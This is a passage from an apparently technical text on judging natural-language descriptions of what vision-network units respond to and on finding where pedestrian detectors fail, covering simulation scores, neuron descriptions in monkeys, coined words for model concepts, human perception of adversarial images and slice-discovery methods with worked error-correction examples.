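A high activation rate shows that pictures made from the description are enough to activate the unit, but not which part of the picture is responsible. A generator prompted with "curly dense coat" will probably draw a whole dog, so a unit that responds to floppy ears could activate too. It helps to also test removing the property from a photograph, because a unit that responds to ears should stay active when an editor straightens the fur. But removal can mislead too. If a unit responds to either coats or umbrellas, deleting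 the coat from a picture that contains both may leave the activation unchanged, even though "coat" is half of the correct description.

The test is also limited by what the generator can produce. Ji and colleagues repeated it on a network trained on satellite images, which the generated pictures hardly resembled. The activation rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. CLIP-Dissect's rate was 43.2%, compared with 56.9%. Street footage from one camera could cause the same problem. A unit that responds to the clothing texture should respond weakly to generated coats, so the test would rightly reject "coat". But it would also reject an accurate description of the texture if the generator couldn't produce that texture.

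### Fit to the images with the strongest responses

In most crowdsourced evaluations, researchers show people the images that activate a unit most and ask how well the description matches them. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this measures only recall, the share of the unit's strong responses that the description covers. The test leaves out weaker responses and images that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

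Suppose a unit in the pedestrian detector is active in 100 of 10,000 street scenes, and all 100 contain a dark coat. Anyone looking at those 100 scenes would probably agree that "dark coat" fits. But if 2,000 of the 10,000 scenes contain dark coats, an engineer who used the description to predict the unit's activity would wrongly expect it to be active in 1,900 of them. The unit may be responding to something that only a few of the coats have, such as a particular texture.

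### Predicting activations from the description

A stricter test is to predict the unit's activations from the description and compare them with the real ones. In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated this test for language models by having a second language model make the predictions. Their simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

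Scores on this scale look better than they are. Let a be the real activation and s the predicted one, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation. The best linear prediction of a is r · s, and the variance that remains is

E[(a − r · s)²] = 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r²

With a correlation of 0.5, the description accounts for a quarter of the variance in the unit's activity. The typical error falls only from 1 standard deviation to √0.75, or about 0.87. The correlation also stays the same if every prediction is ten times too small, an error that would matter to an engineer who wants to know whether an activation is large enough to affect detection.

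Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the score to vision. Because language models read text, they cut each image into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each. They then took the ten images that most activated an entry of a sparse autoencoder. They gave a language model the captions and real activations for five of these images, with activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and had it explain what the active squares had in common. They then gave the same model only this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and had it predict the activation of every square.

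When the researchers shuffled the captions among the squares, the average score in one set-up fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry usable information about where an entry is active. But even the best average score, 0.43, corresponds to less than a fifth of the variance. Scores depended heavily on the autoencoder's design, averaging 0.08 for TopK and 0.35 for a design that selects its entries one after another. The TopK versions kept about 2,450 entries active at once, compared with 38 in Colin and colleagues' study, so their low score may not be typical of TopK in general.

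Drawing half of the test images from the top ten also raises these scores, because the test then contains far more strong responses than ordinary footage does. In the dark-coat example, if the unit and the coat are each treated as present or absent, their correlation is 0.20 over all 10,000 scenes. For the same unit and description, it is 0.82 in a test with five top images and five random ones, one of which shows a dark coat.

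### Whether the score agrees with people and with other measures

In the user check, 16 people did the explaining and predicting themselves for two dictionary entries, "branches" and "water". The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88, and people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 test images, the model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Chiaburu and colleagues excluded six further images on which the entry was inactive and examined them separately. The model recognised four as inactive.

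The interval ranges from almost no agreement to very close agreement, and both entries represent things with common names. The result justifies investigating the score further, but it doesn't show that the score would match people's judgments on an entry for a faint texture.

The researchers also calculated how well each autoencoder reconstructed activations, how many entries it used, several properties of its dictionary, and a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate an entry resemble one another. These measures did not track the simulation score, and they mostly did not correlate with one another. Three pairs had correlations above 0.6 in magnitude, but two of those correlations went in the opposite direction to what theory predicts. All three pairs involved sparsity or properties of the dictionary. Each of the three designs kept its sparsity nearly constant, so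 the correlations with sparsity mostly reflect differences between the designs.

Monosemanticity and the simulation score are both supposed to measure how interpretable an entry is, but they showed no strong relationship. They may measure different things, since a set of similar images can still be hard to describe. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that an entry that does well on one measure will do well on the other. A low simulation score is also hard to interpret by itself, because the fault may lie with the entry, the captions, the explanation or the predictions.

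### Testing descriptions on all images

To avoid depending on the top images, Oikarinen and colleagues measured the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the described concept across the whole ImageNet validation set. They estimated that paying three people to judge all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per description. They instead chose 90 images per description, favouring those likely to affect the correlation most, had two people judge each one, and adjusted the result for the uneven selection.

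Rater errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. The researchers estimated an error rate of 13%. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, raters with that error rate will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,290 others. The researchers therefore combined each image's ratings with a prior probability that the concept was present, so that one stray vote would not count as strong evidence.

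They tested five methods on 100 units from each of two networks. The table shows the average correlations when the prior was the same for every image.

| Method | How it finds a description | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits a concept to the full range of activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations with CLIP's scores | 0.150 | 0.123 |
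| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe the top images | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | An agent runs experiments | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | Matches activations with class labels | 0.126 | 0.077 |

The best result, 0.178, corresponds to about 3% of the variance. Rating errors probably lower all the scores, and the researchers limited each explanation to a single concept, which can't cover a unit that responds to several unrelated things. When they used a model called SigLIP instead of people to judge the images, one version of Linear Explanations scored 0.179 on the ResNet-50 with one concept (about 3% of the variance) and 0.292 with an average of 4.4 concepts (about 9%). But an inspector would find the longer descriptions, which take the form "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", harder to use.

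The two methods that write free text, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, did no better overall than simpler methods that choose descriptions from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the free-text methods concentrate on the strongest responses, which can make a description too specific to fit the weaker ones, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from unit to unit. Both methods may do better on the entries of sparse autoencoders, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things. The raters were not experts, which may have favoured short and familiar descriptions.

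The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because the version of Linear Explanations in the table was built with SigLIP, which also helped to choose the images people judged. But Linear Explanations leads MAIA by enough that an agent's fluent paragraph shouldn't count as better evidence than a single well-fitted word.

### A comparison with neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists face a similar task when they describe real neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to describe neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex. Neurons in V1, an early area, respond mainly to edges and stripes of a particular orientation and spacing, while those in V4, a later area, respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

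Because a monkey can't be shown a million pictures, the researchers used "digital twins", networks trained to predict the recorded responses of individual neurons. They searched 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for the 15 predicted to excite each neuron most and, for neurons with enough baseline activity to be suppressed, the 15 predicted to suppress it most. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for the photographs and condensed each set of captions into a short description. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the researchers searched for the position, size and rotation at which each picture had the strongest predicted effect. They did the same search with random photographs for comparison.

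| Predicted response, compared with natural photographs | From the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, in the top 5% | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| V4, in the bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, in the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, in the bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

These percentages are the share of neurons whose best generated picture reached the threshold, so they do not mean that language captures 96% of a neuron's response. Like the activation rate, the test shows that a description is enough to produce an extreme response, but the researchers did not test whether it predicts intermediate responses. They also kept only neurons whose digital twin was accurate, which excluded 16% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 48% in V4. The excluded neurons may well be harder to describe.

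In a second analysis, Lad and colleagues measured how similar each pair of neurons' preferred images were in terms of brain activity, and compared this with their similarity according to an image model, the detailed captions and the short descriptions. In V4, similarity in brain activity had a correlation of 0.52 with similarity in the image model and 0.36 with similarity in either kind of text. In V1, the correlations were 0.62 for the image model, 0.51 for the captions and 0.23 for the short descriptions. Text therefore preserved some of the relationships between neurons, but less well than the image model did, and shortening the captions lost much more of this information in V1 than in V4.

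The researchers also fed the generated pictures back to the digital twins. The resulting activity correlated with the original pattern at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. They take the V4 result as evidence that the descriptions kept what mattered. Some of the recovery may instead come from the generator, which has to fill in visual detail that the text leaves out. For example, if the text describes a glossy eye, the generator will add the highlights and skin that usually go with one.

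The descriptions often got the content right but not its position, size or orientation, so the search was necessary. They could also miss which changes to an image do not affect a neuron's response. For example, one V4 neuron responded to eye-like shapes whatever the background colour, but the generated pictures did not fully reflect this.

Lad and colleagues could not tell whether the weaker V1 results come from language itself or from the models that generate the captions and images. At least some of what is missing can be described, because neuroscientists have long modelled V1 neurons with a formula for a striped patch of a given orientation and spacing. A description such as "stripes at 30 degrees, four per degree of the visual field" is readable, but few people would put it in a caption.

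The comparison with monkeys may also overstate how well language can describe what a vision network responds to. The researchers tested every description on a digital twin rather than on an animal, and the V4 twin bases its predictions on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Such networks depend less on fragile cues than an ordinary pedestrian detector does, so patterns that people cannot see are less likely to make a description fail on the twin.

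### What captions leave out

All of these methods depend on human descriptions or on models trained on images paired with text, and people writing captions mention objects and scenes much more often than fine visual detail. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* noted that a ready-made captioning model used in earlier research to describe groups of images missed the low-level properties the images shared. Lad and colleagues cite evidence that newer vision-language models still rely more on object identity and scene category than on exact geometry. Even when Chiaburu and colleagues told their captioning model to describe only texture, shapes and colours, the most frequent terms in the resulting explanations were mostly generic.

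The tests often have the same gap. If one model describes a unit, another draws the pictures and a third judges whether the concept is present, the three may agree because they learned from similar material. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their work, where every stage depends on models or photographs closely tied to ImageNet. Their comparison with random photographs shows that the descriptions contain information about each neuron, but not that they would be accurate for other kinds of images.

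An engineer can partly avoid this by testing descriptions on real footage from the detector's own camera, with people judging whether the described property is present, and repeating the test on compressed copies. If "dark coat" predicts the unit's activity in the originals but not in the copies, the description leaves out whatever the compression removed.

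## Deciding whether a cue without a name could be given one

An engineer may know that compression removes something the pedestrian detector needs but have no word for it. Debates about nameless cues tend to conflate three situations. In the first, people can see the cue but have never needed a word for it. In the second, people cannot see it, but an instrument can measure it. In the third, the cue occurs in only one image or one network, so a word for it would have almost no further use.

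### Evidence for each case

If people can see a cue, they should be able to learn it from examples. An assessor could show one group of people images labelled only by whether they activate a unit, then ask them to sort new images the same way. A second group would do the same task with the labels on the first images shuffled. If the first group sorts the new images clearly better, people can recognise the cue and only need to agree on a word for it. Some of the new images must show the cue without the things it usually appears with, and others must show those things without the cue. Otherwise, the first group may have learned to recognise one of those things, such as a coat, instead of the cue.

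If people fail this test but a fixed formula succeeds, the cue is measurable without being visible. Energy in a band of spatial frequencies is an example. Let F(u, v) be the strength of the wave with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it. The energy between two limits is

E = Σ |F(u, v)|²

summed over all waves whose frequency, √(u² + v²), lies between the limits. "Energy between 60 and 100 cycles per image" is then an exact term, even if nobody can see what it refers to. Besides filtering the band out of test footage, the engineer should restore it to the compressed footage and see whether the detector finds the missed pedestrians again. Energy does not record where the light and dark stripes fall. If the original detail brings the missed pedestrians back but random texture of equal energy does not, the detector needs a particular pattern, and the term is incomplete.

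A cue that occurs only once will fail to transfer. In *Natural Jammers*, fine detail from a misclassified photograph carried its wrong label to another photograph in only 0.17% of pairs, although a weak cue could also transfer this rarely. An assessor should test transfer to other images and to other networks separately, because a cue that works on thousands of images but disappears when the engineers retrain the detector could still have a useful name for as long as that version is in service. A miss caused by interference between many features is a worse candidate for a name, because the tiny changes involved are related through the network's weights rather than by anything in the picture.

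### Coining new words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. They treat understanding a model as a communication problem, with new words as the natural solution. New words also help keep researchers from reading human ideas into a network. For example, a unit in a language model that tracked positive and negative feeling became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling it "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind readers that the model's concept probably differs from theirs. Similarly, an engineer who expects a pedestrian detector to respond to people and labels one of its features "upright outline" may be reading a human concept into it.

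Their criterion for a good new word is a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse, while "thing" is so general that it conveys almost no information. For the detector, a list of exact pixel values would be too specific and "fine detail" too vague, but "faint ripples along high-contrast edges" might be about right. The criterion explains why a cue found in a single image is not worth naming. But it has no measure of how often a word must apply or how much it must convey, so two assessors could disagree about a borderline case.

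The demonstrations used Gemma, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word and trained only its embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Because nothing else in the model changed, it behaved exactly as before whenever the new word was absent.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a given length. Gemma had never met the length limits in the test instructions, but it met them much more often with the new word. Another new word, which asked for variety, greatly improved Gemma's chances of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses, while random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten.

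Both of these words conveyed a human concept to the model. An assessor needs a word that conveys a model's concept to people, and only the third demonstration attempted this. The researchers trained a word on the responses that Gemma itself had scored highest and lowest, so that the word would stand for Gemma's own idea of "good". When asked for extremely "good" responses, Gemma wrote ones that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The researchers read examples and noticed effusive language in the first case and a refusal in the second. The new word helped them produce the examples, but they described what they found in ordinary English.

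Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers, and then asked the model what the words meant. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. To check a definition, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. Long definitions closed 83% of the gap, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%. The method sometimes failed. A word that made Gemma overuse "like" closed 103% of the gap, but its definition closed only 32%. The researchers also chose concepts that people already have, so the good results do not show that English can express an unfamiliar one.

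Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief", and the researchers call such terms machine-only synonyms. A description of a vision unit could likewise pass a test run entirely by models and still mean nothing to a person inspecting the network.

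The training method does not work on an ordinary pedestrian detector, because the detector takes no words as input. An engineer could try it on a model with a text encoder, such as CLIP, by training a new word on images with and without the clothing texture. Success would show that CLIP can represent the difference, but people would still have to learn to recognize it. The substitution test is easier to adapt. The assessor could have two groups sort images, one given only a written description and the other taught only from examples. If both groups do equally well, existing words are enough.

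### Concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero taught itself the game by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from it in four steps:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
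2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with weaker lines it considered. Find a direction v in a layer such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and weaker lines. Favour directions with few non-zero entries.
3. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify the direction, and check whether it then finds AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same type.
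4. Keep a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstruct it better than patterns from human games do.

The third step tests whether a direction can be reused, since one that fits only a single position can't be used to teach anything about others. This step also required a student that initially agreed with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of moves. It removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth step removed 27.1% of the remainder.

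Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so together they solved 13 of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 after.

All four players improved, but the study reports no comparison group of players who studied other AlphaZero games. They may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned to expect unconventional moves in general. Schut and colleagues did include such a comparison when they taught networks, and training on a concept's own positions worked better than training on random ones.

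The players learned these concepts from examples and discussed them in the existing language of chess, and nobody coined a word for them. One player called a bishop move clever because it provoked a pawn advance that would later help an attack. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero often differs from people in how it weighs and combines familiar considerations, such as space and the value of pieces. The experiment therefore gives more support to Hewitt and colleagues' claim that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts than to their claim that doing so requires new words. It also concerns only cues that people can see.

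### Cues that belong to the camera or the network

Buckner objects to sorting cues into only signal and noise, and adds a third category, artefacts, which can predict the label without being part of the scene. A lens flare shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Photographers are not misled by it because they know what causes it.

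His closest parallel to the clothing texture is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal that jumps, the sum overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot marks where the jump is, even though the sum's value there is wrong. A camera that sharpens its images can similarly leave faint ripples beside strong edges, and the clothing texture could be such a ripple. If so, an engineer could name it "sharpening ripple", after its cause, and predict which camera settings would remove it, without seeing it.

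Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet only the first seems a safe basis for prediction. Goodman called properties like green projectible, but the best reason he found to prefer them was that people already rely on them. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner replies that this is only a practical reason to trust human categories. Other properties might support prediction just as well, and networks might detect some of them.

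The claim "Pedestrians have this ripple along their clothing" resembles the claim that emeralds are grue, because it fits every training image but fails after the software update. An engineer who knows what causes the ripple can predict this failure, but the detector's accuracy alone isn't enough to predict it.

But a cue people can't perceive may be a real property of the scene. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Buckner therefore proposes tracing how each type of cue arises, checking whether different methods find the same cue, and testing whether changing it has the expected effects.

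Networks of every design may learn the ripple if their training footage comes from the same camera, so their agreement would not show that it is a property of pedestrians. The engineer has to vary the camera too. Adding the ripple to an image may raise the detector's confidence, which shows that the detector uses the ripple, but not that the ripple is evidence of a pedestrian.

Buckner also takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, which is not part of Ilyas and colleagues' definition. His argument shows that a predictive cue need not belong to the scene, but not how many of the cues in image classifiers are artefacts. His documented case from deep learning involves image generators, which sometimes produced pictures with a checkerboard pattern. Researchers traced the pattern to the spacing of one operation and found ways to reduce it.

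### What people can pick up from adversarial images

Experiments on people could show whether the cues behind adversarial images are beyond human perception. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess the labels that networks had given to such images. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 "fooling" images, patterns that resemble no particular object but that AlexNet confidently classified as one. Given AlexNet's label and another picked at random, they chose AlexNet's 74% of the time. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

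Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the last figure is a poor measure of how much people agreed with the network. Participants counted as agreeing with the network if they matched it on only two of 48 images, and half of those with one match counted too. By that standard, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% by chance. In this experiment and a variant of it, none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images.

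They also tested whether people had relied on obvious properties such as colour. For ten of the images, they offered the network's label alongside three labels for things that shared a visible property with the picture. For example, the network called an image with a glowing orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

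Dujmović and colleagues chose the difficult alternatives by their own judgement and used only ten images. But the harder test is fair, because the network had chosen "volcano" from 1,000 labels. People seem to have recognised mostly colour and shape, which they already have words for. The experiments also provide little evidence about faint textures, because the patterns in these images were large and visible.

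Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller changes. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. An attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards another class. With unlimited time, participants chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like the other class. Their answers changed with the question, so they weren't simply picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

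When each pixel value could change by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the named class 52% of the time. A network not used to make the alterations did so 85.3% of the time. Across three experiments with about 390 people each, people's average departure from 50% at this limit was about a fifth of the typical spread between participants (Cohen's d between 0.18 and 0.20). Averaged over limits from 2 to 16, the departure was roughly 4 to 6 percentage points.

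The effect is real but tiny. If each person independently gave the expected answer 52% of the time, a majority vote would need about 1,700 people to be right 95% of the time. No inspector could use such a cue, although the experiments measured people's ordinary judgement without training them to look for it. Still, the result makes the boundary between visible and invisible cues less sharp than the three cases suggest.

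The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues also help show whether different systems reuse the same cue. Alterations made with a convolutional network biased people in the intended direction by 1.5 percentage points, and those made with a transformer did so by 2.5. A fault in one network's weights would not produce both effects. When people compared the two directly, they preferred the transformer's alterations, which followed the edges in the photographs more closely. "Faint changes along edges" therefore partly describes what they were responding to. However, the alterations for the main experiments were made by attacking several networks at once, which favours shared cues, so the results don't show how common such cues are.

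### Terms that only an instrument can apply

People may be unable to recognise a cue even when it has a technical name. Carbon monoxide has a name, a formula and a safe limit, but people can't see or smell it, so they install alarms. If the clothing texture is a sharpening ripple, the manufacturer could state how much energy the detector needs in a given frequency band along the edges of clothing. An engineer could measure that in recorded footage, and software in the car might measure it during a drive, but a driver looking through the windscreen or an inspector watching the footage on a screen could not.

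Knowing the cause of a cue may give people a condition they can check. Anyone can read "camera software version 4 or earlier" from a menu, and that condition would rule out images taken after the update that removed the ripple. But it would still allow images taken through a lens smeared with grease, which might remove the ripple too.

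## Describing in words where a network fails

An assessor who can't name every cue a pedestrian detector uses may still know where it fails. If she knows that it misses people in dark clothing at dusk, the manufacturer can collect more footage of such people, even if nobody knows which cue the detector lacked. A slice is a subset of the data with a shared property, such as all pedestrians in dark clothing. Slice discovery is the search for slices where the error rate is well above average.

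An engineer can fix a list of attributes in advance, label every pedestrian with them, and look for combinations with many errors, but this can only reveal failures that involve the listed attributes. She can also cluster similar errors and then try to say what each cluster has in common. This can reveal failures that nobody expected, but someone has to describe each cluster correctly.

### Searching a fixed list for weak combinations

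Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, use attributes of the kind that appear in an ODD. For pedestrians, their method has four steps:

1. Cut each pedestrian out of the footage and discard the smallest ones, which neither CLIP nor people can label reliably.
2. Have CLIP choose a value for each attribute: age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and whether the picture is blurry. Take size, and occlusion where available, from the dataset's own annotations.
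3. Record whether the network under test found each pedestrian.
4. Score every slice defined by one attribute or by a combination of two, and list the worst.

Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 single slices and 144 pairs, so the search is fast. The score comes from an earlier algorithm called SliceLine:

score = 0.95 · (e_S − e) / e − 0.05 · (n − n_S) / n_S

Here e is the error rate over all n pedestrians, and e_S is the rate over the n_S pedestrians in the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. Suppose a detector misses 7% of 10,000 pedestrians. A slice of 2,000 with 21% missed scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7. A slice of 100 with 35% missed scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 99 = −1.15. If those 100 pedestrians were the people on crutches, the search would rank them below the larger group even though the detector misses them more often. An assessor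 who cares about rare groups should therefore also look at error rates without the size penalty.

### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP often assigns the wrong attribute, which blurs the difference between slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate how often each label is right by checking 60 images per attribute by hand, then use these estimates to correct the error rates. Let p be the share of positive labels that are right and q the share of negative labels that are right. If the observed error rate is a among pedestrians with the label and b among those without it, the corrected rate in the slice is

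(a · q − b · (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

Suppose 80% of the pedestrians CLIP labels "dark clothing" are wearing it, and 90% of those without the label are not. The detector misses 30% of the pedestrians with the label and 12% of those without it. The corrected miss rate for people who really wear dark clothing is (0.30 × 0.9 − 0.12 × 0.2) / 0.7, or about 0.35. This is higher than the observed 0.30 because a fifth of the labeled pedestrians aren't wearing dark clothing, and the detector misses them less often.

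The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are independent of the detector's. Among people who really wear dark clothing, the detector must miss those CLIP labels wrongly as often as those CLIP labels correctly, and the same must hold among everyone else. This assumption could easily be false, since a pedestrian in deep shadow is hard for both networks.

For example, suppose CLIP labels 1,000 pedestrians as wearing dark clothing and leaves 2,000 unlabelled, and that 800 of the first group and 200 of the second actually wear it. The detector misses 300 pedestrians in the first group and 240 in the second, so the observed miss rates are 30% and 12%. Suppose also that it misses half of the wrongly labelled pedestrians, 100 in each group. It then misses 200 of the 800 correctly labelled people in dark clothing and 100 of the 200 whom CLIP failed to label. The true miss rate for people in dark clothing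 is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, which equals the observed rate, so the correction has made the estimate worse.

The correction can also fall short. If the detector misses 180 of the 200 people whose dark clothing CLIP overlooked, and mislabelling makes no difference among people in lighter clothing, the same observed rates imply a true rate of about 0.47.

Gannamaneni and colleagues derive extra terms that remove this error exactly, but leave them out of the search because estimating them for every combination would take too much manual work. They acknowledge that independence does not always hold in their experiments. For a single important attribute, an assessor could avoid assuming independence by checking two samples of CLIP's labels by hand, one from the pedestrians the detector found and one from those it missed.

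The researchers tested the correction on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs annotated with attributes. The network had to recognise that each picture showed a person, which it did 94.4% of the time. Many of its errors involved hats, probably because it classified the hat instead of the wearer.

| Slice | Error with CLIP's labels | Corrected | Error with the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
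| Hat, female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The six worst slices according to the dataset's labels all appeared among the method's top seven. For three of the four slices in the table, the corrected rates were closer to the truth than those from the raw labels. For the fourth, "no beard", the corrected rate was too high by as much as the raw one was too low. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for a warning, but an overestimate could also lead a manufacturer to work on the wrong slice.

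### Weaknesses found in pedestrian models

They then applied the method to three models that find pedestrians. Two are publicly available. One is a Faster R-CNN detector, tested on the driving footage in BDD100k, and the other is SETR, which labels every pixel and was tested on the Cityscapes street scenes. The third, Panoptic-FCN, came from an industrial partner and was tested on railway scenes from RailSem19. The table shows the worst and the largest of the top five slices for each model. The average rates are calculated from the published slice rates and their differences from the average.

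| Model | Average error | Worst slice | Largest slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | Not blurry, occluded: 22.1% | Not blurry: 12.6% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin, adult: 10.5% | Dark skin: 5.9% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64% | Young, dark skin: 100% | Young: 86.6% |

If the Cityscapes result is right, SETR misses people with dark skin about four times as often as it misses the average pedestrian. A manufacturer would need to know that, and could respond by collecting more footage. Both miss rates would probably be higher on new streets, because the test included the Cityscapes training images, which SETR had presumably learned from.

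The BDD100k result is harder to believe. All five of the worst slices contain "not blurry", which would mean that the detector does worse on sharp pictures of people than on blurred ones. But on this dataset, CLIP's label "not blurry" was right only 48% of the time, and "blurry" 71% of the time. The correction divides the difference between the two observed error rates by p + q − 1, here 0.19, which makes the difference more than five times as large. The 48% is uncertain by about six points, and at 42% the correction would multiply the difference by nearly eight. A small correlation between CLIP's mistakes and the detector's could therefore produce most of this weakness.

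The 100% figure for young people with dark skin on the railway has a similar problem. Its published distance from the average implies a corrected rate of about 110%, which is impossible, so the researchers apparently capped it at 100%. For each of these slices, an assessor should check a few hundred pedestrians by hand before reporting the weakness.

Even with perfect labels, the list would miss failures that depend on the surroundings. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* that tests of driving systems focus too much on varying the properties of single objects in isolation. Their examples include a system that recognises people in front of buildings but not in front of a park, and one that can't pick out a person in a crowd. They propose seven levels of description, with the single object in the middle, its parts and attributes below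 and its surroundings above. The proposal is conceptual, but it shows how quickly a list grows when it must include relations between objects.

### Grouping the errors before naming them

Clustering can find a network's failures without a list prepared in advance. An engineer represents each image by its activations in some network, such as CLIP, and an algorithm groups images that have similar activations and are often misclassified. A person or a language model then has to describe what the images in a group share.

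Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three such methods on the CelebA task. The top slice from one of them, DOMINO, had 11,726 images, an error rate of 62%, and 64% of all the network's errors. But DOMINO's suggested descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person", which would be little help in finding more such pictures. Another method, Spotlight, found a slice with a 92% error rate but gave no description. Only the third method's output mentioned hats, and it did not identify the combinations of attributes that made errors most frequent.

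A person might still find a good description for these clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. DOMINO and a second algorithm, PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors.

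Each participant saw 20 images from each of 12 sets. For each set, they described in words a group of images on which the network did worse, then marked which of the 20 images fitted the description. Three people described each set, which gave 180 hypotheses, 120 of them about the 40 slices from the two algorithms.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers collected up to 40 images that matched its wording and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the network's accuracy on the whole class. They found enough matching images (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

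| Source of the images | Hypotheses that were correct | Images matching the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |

Both algorithms' slices had significantly more matching images than the random errors did, but only DOMINO's led to significantly more correct hypotheses. People looking at random errors were right about a third of the time, so some of the network's weaknesses were easy to guess. The untested hypotheses also matter, because a description that fits fewer than 15 images may refer to a rare condition, which is often the kind a manufacturer has failed to train for.

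The three people who saw the same slice often disagreed. They gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices, including one they agreed showed broccoli on pizza, and three different descriptions for 30%. An assessor who relies on one person's description of a cluster may well find that a colleague describes the same pictures differently.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

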